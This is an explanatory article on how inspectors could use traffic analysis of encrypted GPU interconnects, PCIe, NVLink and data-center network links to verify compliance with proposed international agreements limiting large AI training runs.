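# Traffic analysis of encrypted accelerator interconnects and data-center links

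## What is traffic analysis of an AI data center, and why would an inspector need it?

Traffic analysis means inferring what a communication is about without reading it, from the length, timing and number of the messages and from who exchanges them. Signals intelligence has used it since the early days of military radio, when a sudden rise in messages from an enemy headquarters could reveal a coming attack even though nobody had broken the cipher. The same method can apply to an AI data center, where chips spend much of their working time sending numbers to one another. Data centers increasingly encrypt the links between chips. Encryption hides the numbers, but anyone with access to the cable can still see how much the chips send and how often.

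Under an agreement on AI, an inspector might have that access. The inspector checks that the operator, the party that runs the data center, complies with the agreement. To do this, the inspector uses a tap, a device that copies or counts the traffic on a link. If the link is encrypted, the tap provides only metadata, which is everything observable about the traffic except its content. How useful the metadata is depends heavily on where the tap is and what traffic normally travels there.

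### A cluster from the inside out

The basic unit of an AI cluster is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a convenient example because NVIDIA publishes a bandwidth for each of its links. It holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). Each GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory inside its own package and reads it at 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s).

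The CPU sends the accelerator its programs and data. In a conventional server this traffic runs over PCI Express (PCIe), the industry's standard connection for add-in hardware. The sixth generation of PCIe carries up to 256 GB/s over sixteen lanes, according to insideHPC's *PCI-SIG Releases PCIe 6.0 Specification* (2022). That figure is the total for both directions. The reference page *PCIe Gen6* lists 128 GB/s in each direction, of which about 118 GB/s is left for data after error correction and other overhead. In the Vera Rubin rack, the CPU connects to the GPUs over a proprietary link, NVLink-C2C, at 1.8 TB/s, seven times the speed of PCIe 6.0, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The Rubin GPU also keeps a sixteen-lane PCIe interface, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes.

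The scale-up interconnect is the set of very fast links that let the accelerators in a server or rack work almost as one machine. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, runs over copper and gives each Rubin GPU 3 TB/s to its neighbours, or 216 TB/s across the rack. Older descriptions give higher numbers. NVIDIA still quoted 3.6 TB/s per GPU at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, but Amir reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) that the company had since lowered its specifications.

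The scale-out fabric connects the racks using Ethernet or InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers. Each Rubin GPU has 0.45 TB/s of bandwidth on this network, roughly a seventh of its NVLink bandwidth. These longer links use optical fibre because copper works over only a few metres at such speeds. Many sites also have a separate storage network, which the servers use to fetch training data and save copies of the model.

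The last link leaves the building and carries relatively little traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, estimates the load for 256 GPUs of NVIDIA's older Hopper generation, all answering users' questions. Published figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek imply that such a group produces about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) of output per second. Each token leaves in a wrapper of about 250 bytes, so the group sends 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). On the same assumptions, a site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gb/s. A single Rubin GPU can send three times as much into the scale-out fabric. The estimate covers text only. According to the note, data on the real mix of traffic at a data center's edge was unavailable, so its cost calculation allows for a hundred times more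 traffic.

On a common scale, per GPU and with both directions of each link added together, the figures look like this:

| Connection | What it joins | GB/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| On-package memory | A Rubin GPU and its own memory | 19,200 |
| NVLink | 72 GPUs in a rack | 3,000 |
| NVLink-C2C | One CPU and two GPUs | 900 (half of the shared link) |
| Scale-out fabric | Racks in a cluster | 450 |
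| PCIe 6.0, sixteen lanes | CPU and accelerator in a conventional server | 256 |
| Outside link | Data center and the world | about 0.0004 (estimated traffic on Hopper GPUs, not capacity) |

### Why training and inference both produce traffic

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the search for good weights. The accelerators run a batch of examples through the model, measure how wrong the outputs are, and compute a gradient, which shows how much and in which direction a small change to each weight would change the error. They then adjust all the weights slightly and start on the next batch. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times over weeks or months. Inference uses the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a user's prompt one token at a time.

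In both cases, accelerators must exchange data if the model is too large to fit in one accelerator's memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. A Rubin GPU holds 288 GB, so at least four must share the model, and each needs intermediate results from the others before it can continue.

To finish training sooner, developers run many copies of the model in parallel on different examples. Each copy computes its own gradient, so the copies' weights would diverge if they didn't combine their gradients. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation in which many accelerators add up their results and each receives the total. For example, if four copies compute gradients of 2, 4, −1 and 3 for one weight, each receives the sum, 8. Each then divides by four and applies the same average, 2, so the copies still have identical weights when the next step begins.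 The real operation covers every weight in the model, so the amount of data exchanged grows with the model's size. The all-reduce also gives training a rhythm, because in the standard method no copy can finish its update until it receives the total.

Inference also generates a lot of network traffic, even though it has no gradients to pool. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain many specialised sub-networks and send each token through a few of them. When the experts are spread over many GPUs, any GPU may need to send data to any other. NVIDIA describes this all-to-all traffic as a critical requirement for running DeepSeek's R1 model at scale. According to nacicankaya, DeepSeek spread one serving unit over four servers to read prompts and another over eighteen servers to write the answers.

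Heavy traffic inside a cluster is therefore poor evidence of training. Traffic at the edge of a pod is better evidence. A pod is a group of accelerators with fast internal links and a monitored or limited link to the outside. A pod that serves a model can work alone and send out little more than text, but pods that train one model together in the usual way have to exchange gradients at every training step.

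### What encryption leaves visible

AES-GCM, a standard cipher for protecting network links, turns a thousand-byte message into a thousand bytes that look random, plus a 16-byte tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. An observer can therefore still tell how long the message is. A sender can disguise the length with dummy bytes, called padding, but padding uses bandwidth and ordinary encryption does not include it.

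Encrypted data still has to travel across the network in packets, and each packet has to cross a physical link at some moment on its way to a destination. Encryption can hide the packet's content, called the payload, but the header usually has to stay partly readable because the switches along the route use it. The header is the set of fields in front of the payload that specify where the packet goes and how to handle it.

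Take one encrypted packet on the fibre between two racks. A tap could record:

- its size, 4,200 bytes
- its timing, 31 microseconds after the packet before it
- its direction, out of rack 3 rather than into it
- its endpoints, a network card in rack 3 and another in rack 9
- a clear header field, for instance a priority mark that tells switches to forward this packet ahead of others
- its contribution to volume, another 4,200 bytes on the day's count for that link.

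How precise the endpoints are, and which header fields remain clear, varies with the encryption protocol.

An inspector can learn almost nothing from a single record of this sort, but may learn something from a few billion. For example, if every GPU in fifty racks sends the same number of bytes within the same half-second, and this burst repeats every ten seconds for two months, the GPUs are probably training a model. An all-reduce at each training step would produce this pattern, whereas requests to a chat service normally would not, because they rise and fall with the users' day. However, an operator who knows about the tap can try to alter the traffic to prevent this inference.

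### Why an inspector might have nothing else

As of December 2026, no treaty that restricts large training runs and provides for inspection is in force, though such agreements have been proposed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how governments could check a rule against training runs above an agreed amount of computation. They chose that rule partly because the size of a run sometimes serves as a proxy for the risk from the resulting system. In their scenario, the United States and China verify each other's conduct, and the likely violator is a well-resourced state. One of their more promising mechanisms, a cap on the bandwidth out of each pod, relies on the difference in data volume between inference text and training gradients.

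In that setting, the inspector has no reason to believe the operator's account of what the chips are doing, and the operator has no reason to let a rival's inspector read the traffic. According to nacicankaya, the storage network carries training data and model weights, the scale-out fabric carries gradients and intermediate results, and the management network carries training scripts and users' prompts. Anyone who could read all of this could copy the model, learn the methods behind it and read customers' conversations.

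*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because disclosing even basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategic information. The board lists bandwidth monitors, which could be added to existing hardware, as one possible compromise. They would record communication patterns over time but could not reveal anything about the computation inside. This makes them weaker evidence and also easier for an operator to accept. The board found no consensus that hardware-based verification between states is feasible. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

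Some operators could not hand over the content even if they wanted to. Confidential computing runs a workload so that the machine's owner cannot read its data, and it keeps the encryption keys in a hardware-isolated area of the chip called the trusted execution environment (TEE). This was still the exception in April 2026, when nacicankaya wrote that NVIDIA was moving toward encrypted links across its platform while Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct accelerators left theirs unencrypted. Where encryption runs outside a TEE, the operator normally holds the session keys and can store them for later disclosure. How much an inspector must rely on metadata therefore depends on both the hardware and what the operator has agreed to reveal.

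### Network taps among six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out six layers of verification for the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. One layer consists of security features inside the AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps, and analog sensors that measure quantities such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so using several together would give redundancy.

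In this scheme, taps help check that a declared workload ran as declared and that a known data center is not secretly running another large workload. Finding hidden data centers or testing whether a declared model is safe requires other mechanisms.

The operator first declares what the cluster is running. Both sides vet the taps, which sit in tamper-evident housings on the connections of every accelerator or, more coarsely, every server. The taps log random samples, since a full record would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. The samples include kernels, the small programs that accelerators execute. The inspector then reruns some of the kernels on chips that both sides have secured and checks whether the logged data fit the declared code. Baker and colleagues call this final check an unsolved problem.

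Choosing where to place a tap is hard. A tap on each chip would capture almost everything, but it would have to handle terabytes per second on proprietary links such as NVLink, or on memory that shares a package with the processor. At the server, the rates fall to around 100 GB/s and the equipment is more open and modular, but the tap misses any traffic that stays inside the server. nacicankaya points out that taps can miss much more as scale-up groups grow. Google's TPU pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators, and an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without sending traffic through a tap on the links between pods. The copper links in a rack are also harder to tap than optical fibre. A simple splitter can divert some of the light from a fibre, whereas a copper tap has to capture the electrical signal and send it on again.

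Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. The same note estimates that taps on the outside link would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center, and taps on the optical parts of the scale-out fabric roughly 0.2 to 1.5%, excluding the physical security around them. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, already uses dozens of comparable devices to record trading traffic. To keep content from the inspector, the note proposes that the tap record headers, timestamps and hashes (short fingerprints of the data), while the operator stores the data itself and later produces selected pieces for checking in a secure facility.

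Baker and colleagues state that taps would be useful only if the data between chips is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. They suggest disclosing keys only to chips under the operator's supervision, or leaving confidential computing off during regular operation. They reach this conclusion because they want the tap to match the content of traffic against a declaration. The conclusion is less obviously right for a coarser question, such as whether a pod is taking part in a large training run at all, because the size, timing and volume of encrypted packets might reveal the exchange of gradients.

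## What does GPU confidential computing hide on PCIe and NVLink, and what stays visible?

Chipmakers designed confidential computing for customers such as a bank that rents GPUs in someone else's data center and doesn't want the data center's owner to read its data. Security researchers therefore look for anything the owner could still find out and report it as a leak. An inspector might be able to use the same leak as evidence, but the owner controls the whole machine, while an inspector has only the access that the agreement grants. The operator under inspection may be both the owner and the customer, in which case it can read everything and the encryption keeps out only the inspector.

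What stays visible depends on where the observer is:

- **Host memory.** Software running with the machine owner's privileges reads the memory that the CPU and GPU share.
- **The PCIe bus.** A probe between the CPU and the GPU records the packets that pass.
- **NVLink.** A tap records the traffic between GPUs.

Host memory is the most revealing of these, but an inspector who reads it has to trust software on the operator's own server.

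### A transfer from the CPU to the GPU

Confidential mode needs both a CPU and a GPU that support it. The CPU runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the server's owner never holds. The GPU keeps data unencrypted in a protected region of its own memory because it has to compute on it. The weak point is the PCIe link between the CPU and GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) notes that analyzers that quietly record everything on this link are common in the industry.

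NVIDIA has published only an outline of how data crosses the link. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in much of the rest. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers and watched them work with an H100, a GPU of the Hopper generation. A copy to the GPU goes roughly like this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, its NVIDIA driver and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which both parties arrive at the same secret by sending messages that don't reveal it to an eavesdropper.
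2. Both sides derive 44 keys from the secret. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, the units that move bulk data. Each of the eight engines has separate keys for each direction, and separate keys again for applications and for system software.
3. The GPU sends a signed report of its identity and firmware, and the virtual machine checks it before any program runs. This check is called attestation.
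4. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data with AES-GCM and puts the result in a staging buffer, or "bounce buffer". This is a stretch of ordinary shared memory that the GPU can read, and so can the machine's owner.
5. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the GPU's protected memory.

Results come back by the same route in reverse.

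The two ends also keep a count of messages and mix it into the encryption, so the same file sent twice produces unrelated ciphertext. An observer can't match the ciphertext to a file it has seen before, but it can still see the size of the transfer. A 40 GB copy that recurs every hour is therefore recognisable by its size, both in host memory and on the PCIe bus. An NVLink tap would record none of it, because the data never travels between GPUs.

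### Encrypting the PCIe link itself

Staging is slow because the CPU has to encrypt everything in software and then make an extra copy. A newer approach combines the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). TDISP sets out how a confidential virtual machine admits a device to its trusted area, after which the GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. IDE then encrypts the packets in hardware as they enter the PCIe link.

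IDE always hides the payload, but much of the header has to stay clear for any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU. In basic IDE, the clear fields include the memory address that a packet reads or writes. PCIe 6.0 added an option called partial header encryption because those addresses could give information away. Chhabriya (2024), in *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe*, lists its settings. Each one hides the lower part of the address, along with the "byte enable" fields, which mark the bytes that count at either end of a request. The upper part of the address stays readable, so an observer can still place each access within a block of memory:

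| Setting | Address bits hidden | What the clear bits still locate |
|---|---|---|
| Off | None | The exact bytes |
| 1 | 2 to 17 | A 256 KB block |
| 2 | 2 to 25 | A 64 MB block |
| 3 | 2 to 33 | A 16 GB block |
| 4 | 2 to 41 | A 4 TB block |

With the option off, a bus probe could record addresses rising steadily through memory, which would suggest a long copy such as loading a model. At the strongest setting, one block is larger than a Rubin GPU's memory, so the address reveals little beyond which device is involved. No setting hides a packet's size, direction or timing.

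An operator has good reason to insist that any probe only listen, because a device able to inject packets could use known flaws in PCIe encryption to corrupt the operator's work. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three flaws that let someone with access to the link make a receiver accept stale or incorrect data. The flaws don't expose the payload, so they wouldn't help an inspector read it.

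It's hard to say how soon the newer route will be common, because the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as an option for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, including the B200 GPU. nacicankaya disagrees about the B200, saying it has a PCIe 5.0 interface without native TDISP support, and names the later B300 as the first suitable model. Software support also came late. Gu and colleagues cite release notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590, under which Hopper and Blackwell both still relied on staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption only in February 2026.

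The change would hide most of what an inspector can learn from host memory, because without a staging buffer the data no longer passes through memory that the machine's owner can read.

### What an H100 leaves readable in host memory

Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU, and they checked each one for leaks:

| Path | What it carries | What stays exposed |
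|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Requests to the GPU's control processor, and its replies | Queue metadata in plain text |
| Control-processor transfers | Small reads and writes of GPU memory | Timing that varies with size |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves at each new fault |
| Unified memory | Pages that move between CPU and GPU memory | Queue pointers and completion signals of one setup channel |
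| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed memory | The orders themselves, and their completion signals |
| CUDA (NVIDIA's programming platform) | Users' data, model weights and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The CUDA path carries the models and the training data, and the team could say the least about it. They saw which keys the software requested and inferred that it encrypts bulk data in the staging buffer, as NVIDIA describes.

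The driver commands gave the most detailed result. The researchers recorded every command through their modified driver, inside the virtual machine and before encryption. They identified the commands using the encodings of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit. In the shared memory outside the virtual machine, where an outsider could look, the content of each command was unreadable.

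The frame around each command, however, was in plain text and included a sequence number, a checksum and the number of queue slots that the command filled. Two pointers showed which commands were waiting. When a command fills more than one slot, the count can identify its type "with high accuracy", according to Gu and colleagues. The queue is also easy to find. The table that lists its location begins with the table's own address, so an attacker can scan memory in steps of 4,096 bytes for a location that contains its own address.

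The timing result covers only transfers to and from the control processor. The team timed all 4,394 of them over the life of one virtual machine, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed time needed to issue the command was much larger than any difference due to size. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could tell large control messages from small ones. Gradient exchanges run to gigabytes and don't use this path.

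An inspector could learn something from these leaks. For example, scrubbing orders follow when software frees GPU memory, so a burst of them might mark the end of a job. A bus probe should pick up the same plain-text queue fields whenever the GPU fetches them, since this mode doesn't encrypt the link itself. But it would be unwise to base an agreement on these leaks, because a driver update could remove them. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata and evening out the timing, and the operator would have a legitimate reason to install such an update.

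### Sizes and rhythms on a B200

Bulk transfers are a more promising source of information, because a bug fix can't reduce the size of a large model. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance overhead of confidential mode by running the same workloads on a server with eight B200s, with the mode on and then off. Some of their measurements also show how the traffic is structured.

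In one test, Asad and Grunseid copied about 8.9 GB from a GPU to the CPU and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function. The calls averaged about 517 KB, which matched the size of the staging buffer. At that size, a 10 GB copy would become about 19,000 equal pieces. This splitting obscures where one array of numbers ends and the next begins, but it doesn't change the total size. They counted the calls inside the virtual machine, so the result shows how the driver divides the data. PCIe divides each piece again into far smaller packets on the bus, which they did not probe.

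The encrypted path ran at about 10 GB/s per GPU, because a single CPU core handled each GPU's encryption. Loading 150 GB of weights onto one GPU would take 15 seconds at that rate, and anyone counting bytes on the bus would learn roughly how much of the model that GPU holds. Afterwards the weights stay on the GPU, and the bus carries comparatively little traffic.

During inference, the remaining traffic is mostly commands, plus a small copy back to the CPU each time the model produces new tokens. With encryption on, each inference step took about 6 to 22 milliseconds in the tests, while a training step took between 2 and 18 seconds. Someone probing the bus might be able to tell inference from training by this timing alone. Asad and Grunseid didn't try it, and an operator could add dummy copies to obscure the timing.

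Counting commands looks less useful, because the operator can make the same work appear as many commands or as one. In a synthetic test, one inference step took 181 submissions when the CPU sent each program to the GPU separately, but only one when the software bundled them into a "graph", which the GPU runs as a unit. It's also unclear where an observer should count. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each submission, which Asad and Grunseid attribute to the encrypted channel to the control processor. Gu and colleagues could read that processor's queue fields, but they could not trace program launches through NVIDIA's closed software.

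Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13%. A step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 for a model with 41 billion weights, and 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16 for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. The reported range excludes a run of the 41-billion-weight model with less precise 8-bit numbers, which had a 24% slowdown. They attribute all of the slowdown to encrypting traffic between GPUs. An operator who wanted to keep an inspector from reading that traffic could probably accept a 10% slowdown.

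When training spans many servers, network cards normally read GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this on the B200, so data for another server must first go through the CPU's memory by the 10 GB/s route, although a common 400 Gb/s network port can carry 50 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, but large confidential runs on this hardware would presumably be slow. nacicankaya likewise doubts that encrypted transfers between servers will have low overhead before the Rubin generation. Any gradients that leave a confidential B200 server must cross PCIe, where a bus probe could count them.

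### NVLink encryption by generation

Inside a server, gradients travel over NVLink, and NVIDIA's protection of that link has changed with each generation:

| Generation and mode | CPU–GPU link | NVLink | Protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | Encrypted through staging buffers | Not in use | 1 GPU |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" | Encrypted through staging buffers | Plain text | 8 GPUs and 4 switches |
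| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Staging buffers, or TDISP and IDE where supported | Encrypted | Up to 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

NVIDIA left NVLink encryption out of Hopper's multi-GPU mode to improve performance, so a tap on those links would capture unencrypted gradients even with confidential computing switched on. Blackwell added NVLink encryption within a single server. NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin as having one security domain that spans the whole rack, and VentureBeat called it the first platform to do this.

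Traffic analysis of encrypted NVLink is difficult for an inspector because the format of the encrypted packets is not public. Outsiders don't know which header fields are unencrypted, whether the hardware pads short messages, or what an idle link transmits. Idle traffic matters because a tap can measure data volume only if it can distinguish data from filler.

Speed tests reveal little about what stays visible. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption cut the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18% and raised the delay of a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. These figures don't show whether the lost bandwidth comes from extra bytes on the wire or from time spent encrypting.

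Physical access is no easier, because NVLink runs over copper. nacicankaya describes tapping it either by building a copying function into the switch chip, which would need NVIDIA's cooperation, or by inserting a signal repeater with an extra output, which would need the help of the repeater's maker. Either way, the inspector would still lack a public description of the encrypted packets.

### How common is encryption between accelerators?

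Much of this difficulty disappears if the links are unencrypted. In an April 2026 note, nacicankaya claimed that most of the computing power used for frontier AI ran on unencrypted internal networks. The note lists accelerators from Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Groq as having unencrypted links. An inspector would want to check the note's assessment against each maker's documentation before relying on it.

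NVIDIA's confidential mode is off until someone switches it on. On Hopper it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, and on Blackwell it covers at most eight GPUs and blocks the fast route to other servers. A company training a large model in its own data center on either generation had little reason to use it.

That reason may grow. Vera Rubin has since gone into production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. It doesn't give the share of their GPUs that run with the feature on. NVIDIA also now offers a version for AI developers who run their models on dedicated machines without a virtual machine and want to keep the infrastructure provider out. An agreement that assumes unencrypted links could be out of date within one hardware generation.

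### What a neighbour can learn from a busy link

NVLink traffic can reveal a lot even to an attacker who never sees a packet. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) showed this on two older systems that don't encrypt NVLink, one with P100 GPUs and one with V100s in Google's cloud. The attacker is another user of the same machine, whose program runs on a different GPU but shares a link with the victim's.

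The attacking program repeatedly copies a 256-byte packet between GPUs and times each copy. The copy takes longer when the victim is also using the link. Even a 4-byte transfer by the victim could slow it by more than 10%. Over time, the delays show when the victim communicates and how heavily.

Zhang and colleagues recorded 50 such traces for each of 18 applications, eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks in training. They trained a classifier on four-fifths of the traces and tested it on the rest. They scored it by F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications and reaches 100% when there are none. With two GPUs, the best scores from delays alone were 96.8% on the cloud machine and 82.7% on the P100 system. With eight GPUs, those scores were 73.4% and 82.3%.

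Contention comes from the link being busy, so encrypting the data should not remove it. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test encrypted links or the switched NVLink networks that newer servers use. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode on Hopper assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine, so there is no co-tenant to spy on it.

An inspector with a working tap could count the bytes directly, without disturbing anything, whereas a co-tenant has to run a program on the machine and infer the victim's traffic from that program's delays. But the victims in these experiments did nothing to disguise themselves, and the classifier only had to distinguish among 18 already known programs. An operator under inspection knows about the tap and may be running something that no inspector has a trace of. *NVBleed* is good evidence that traffic patterns on a GPU interconnect differ between workloads,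 but much weaker evidence that an inspector could identify a workload whose owner wants to hide it.

### Why NVIDIA switches the counters off

The simplest way to learn how much data crosses NVLink would be to read the GPU's performance counters, which are hardware tallies that developers use to tune their programs. On NVIDIA's chips, one of these counters records the total bytes received over NVLink.

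Zhang and colleagues also showed that the "total" counters on a shared link included other users' traffic, even between separate virtual machines in Google's cloud, where an attacker could install an older driver to regain access to the counters. From these readings, the team could tell which of a set of 3D characters another customer was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%. Adding the counters to the timing data also raised the eight-GPU scores for identifying applications, to 85.4% on the cloud machine and 90.9% on the P100 system.

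In full confidential mode, NVIDIA therefore disables the counters and restricts other instruments. Asad and Grunseid found that profiling tools could not trace programs on the GPU, and that a standard timing function sometimes returned negative durations. The server's management controller, which technicians use for remote maintenance, normally has access to performance counters, but Nertney and Mandakolathur state that confidential mode limits it to basic information about the card's health. Gu and colleagues measured the effect on the GPU's control registers by reading about 4.2 million locations. Confidential mode reduced the share that returned a value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, and NVIDIA has not documented what those are for.

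As a result, an inspector can't easily check the GPU's byte count against the tap's. A mismatch would point to a hidden link or a faulty tap. Without working counters, measuring NVLink traffic requires hardware on the link. The GPU's signed attestation report can't replace the counters, because its 64 records cover firmware and configuration, not the work done.

As an exception, NVIDIA offers developers a mode called CC-DevTools, which keeps all the encryption on but leaves the counters readable. An operator could run in this mode and share byte counts without exposing any content. But the readings would reach the inspector through the operator's software, so the inspector would need some way to confirm that nobody had changed them.

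## Which header fields do network encryption protocols leave readable?

NVLink's encrypted packet format is secret, but the formats used on Ethernet are public standards, so both sides of an agreement can work out in advance what a tap on an Ethernet cable would record. Besides each packet's length, most protocols leave an identifier or counter of their own unencrypted. They differ mainly in how well they hide who is communicating and in whether an observer can separate one transfer from another.

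### One packet without encryption

Suppose a GPU in one rack sends 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes) of gradients to a GPU in another. Many Ethernet clusters would use RoCEv2 for this. The name stands for "RDMA over Converged Ethernet, version 2", and RDMA (remote direct memory access) means that a network card writes straight into another machine's memory. RoCEv2 carries at most 4,096 bytes of data per packet, so the transfer takes 16,384 packets. A typical one is 4,158 bytes long:

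- 14 bytes of Ethernet header, with the hardware (MAC) addresses for the current hop
- 20 bytes of IP header, with the network addresses of the two cards, the packet's length and its priority
- 8 bytes of UDP header, with two port numbers (destination port 4791 means RoCEv2)
- 12 bytes of transport header, with the type of operation, the number of the connection at the receiving end (its "queue pair") and a sequence number
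- 4,096 bytes of payload
- 8 bytes of checksums.

The first packet of a write has an extra 16 bytes of header, which hold the memory address to write to, an access key and the total length of the write. On an unencrypted link, an inspector could read the length, 67,108,864 bytes, from that one packet.

The table shows what remains readable in the typical packet under each protocol with ordinary settings. Ultra Ethernet replaces RoCEv2 with its own transport, so the last row describes an equivalent packet with the same payload.

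| Protection | Addresses | Ports | Operation type | Connection identifier | Sequence number | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both cards | Clear | Clear | Queue pair | 24 bits, per connection | 4,158 |
| MACsec | MAC addresses only | Hidden | Hidden | Sending port only | 32 bits, per cable and direction | 4,190 |
| IPsec ESP, transport mode | Both cards | Hidden | Hidden | 32-bit key index | 32 bits, per key index | 4,194 |
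| IPsec ESP, tunnel mode | Tunnel ends | Hidden | Hidden | Key index of the tunnel | 32 bits, per tunnel | 4,214 |
| PSP | Both cards | Outer ports only | Hidden by default | 32-bit key index, one per connection | None, but a 64-bit value unique to each packet | 4,198 |
| Ultra Ethernet TSS | Both cards | Outer ports only | Hidden by default | 24-bit group number | 48 bits, per sending card | 4,226 |

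### MACsec protects one cable at a time

MACsec (IEEE 802.1AE) inserts a tag after the two MAC addresses and encrypts everything after the tag, including the IP addresses. The tag contains a marker for MACsec, a few flags, a 32-bit packet number and usually an identifier for the sending port. In a routed network, the MAC addresses identify only the devices at the two ends of the cable, which anyone tapping it already knows. An observer can see the size and time of every packet but can't tell which GPU sent it.

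The packet number counts every packet the port sends under one key, regardless of transfer. An inspector could use it to check whether the tap is missing packets. If the number rises by 10,000 while the tap logs 9,990 packets, the tap has missed ten.

Each switch decrypts the packet, looks up its destination and encrypts it again with the next cable's key, so the whole packet is unencrypted inside the switch. Many switches have a mirror port that copies traffic to a monitoring device, and a tap there would record the gradients. An operator who encrypts to protect those gradients would presumably refuse the tap unless something reliably removed the payload first.

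MACsec's original cipher settings also have an option to leave the first 30 or 50 bytes after the tag unencrypted. Thirty bytes cover the IP and UDP headers in IPv4, and fifty cover them in IPv6. With this option on, a tap on the cable would reveal the cards' IP addresses and UDP ports.

### IPsec in transport mode and tunnel mode

IPsec encrypts a packet at one endpoint and decrypts it at the other, so the switches in between never hold the plaintext. The IETF defined the current version of its packet format, Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP), in 2005. An ESP packet begins with two unencrypted 32-bit fields. The receiver uses the first, the Security Parameter Index (SPI), to find the right key. The second is a sequence number that rises by one with each packet.

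In transport mode, ESP places its header between the IP header and the UDP header. It leaves the two cards' addresses readable but encrypts the ports, the operation type and the queue pair. It also encrypts the field that identifies the contents as UDP, because that field is in a trailer at the end of the packet.

Tunnel mode encrypts the entire original packet, including its addresses, and puts a new IP header in front. The new addresses often belong to gateways, for example one at the edge of each pod. An observer between the gateways can see that the two pods are exchanging data but not which of their GPUs are involved.

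At 400 Gb/s, a card sending full packets uses up all 4.3 billion sequence numbers in about six minutes. IPsec can use 64-bit sequence numbers to avoid running out, but each packet carries only the lower 32 bits. A tap that records continuously can count how often the visible number wraps around.

### PSP gives each connection its own label

Google runs many tenants' work on the same machines and wanted to isolate the tenants from one another. According to Google Cloud engineer Hassas Yeganeh, this required encrypting each connection separately. Google's protocol for this is PSP (PSP Security Protocol). Each PSP connection has its own SPI, so an observer can separate transfers that an IPsec tunnel would mix together.

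PSP puts a new UDP header and its own 16-byte header in front of the encrypted data. The PSP header shows whether the contents are TCP or UDP, which ESP hides. It has no sequence number, but it does have a 64-bit initialization vector, which the cipher needs and which must never repeat under the same key. If a card generates these values by counting up, an observer can also use them to count packets, but a card could generate them another way.

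The source port in the new UDP header gives an observer a second label for each connection, although two connections can share a label by chance. A large network has several equally good routes between two cards, and switches usually choose one by hashing the packet's addresses and ports. PSP encrypts the original ports, so the sender hashes the connection and uses the result as the outer source port, which keeps the connection's packets on the same route. Linux scrambles the hash before sending it, to limit what it could reveal.

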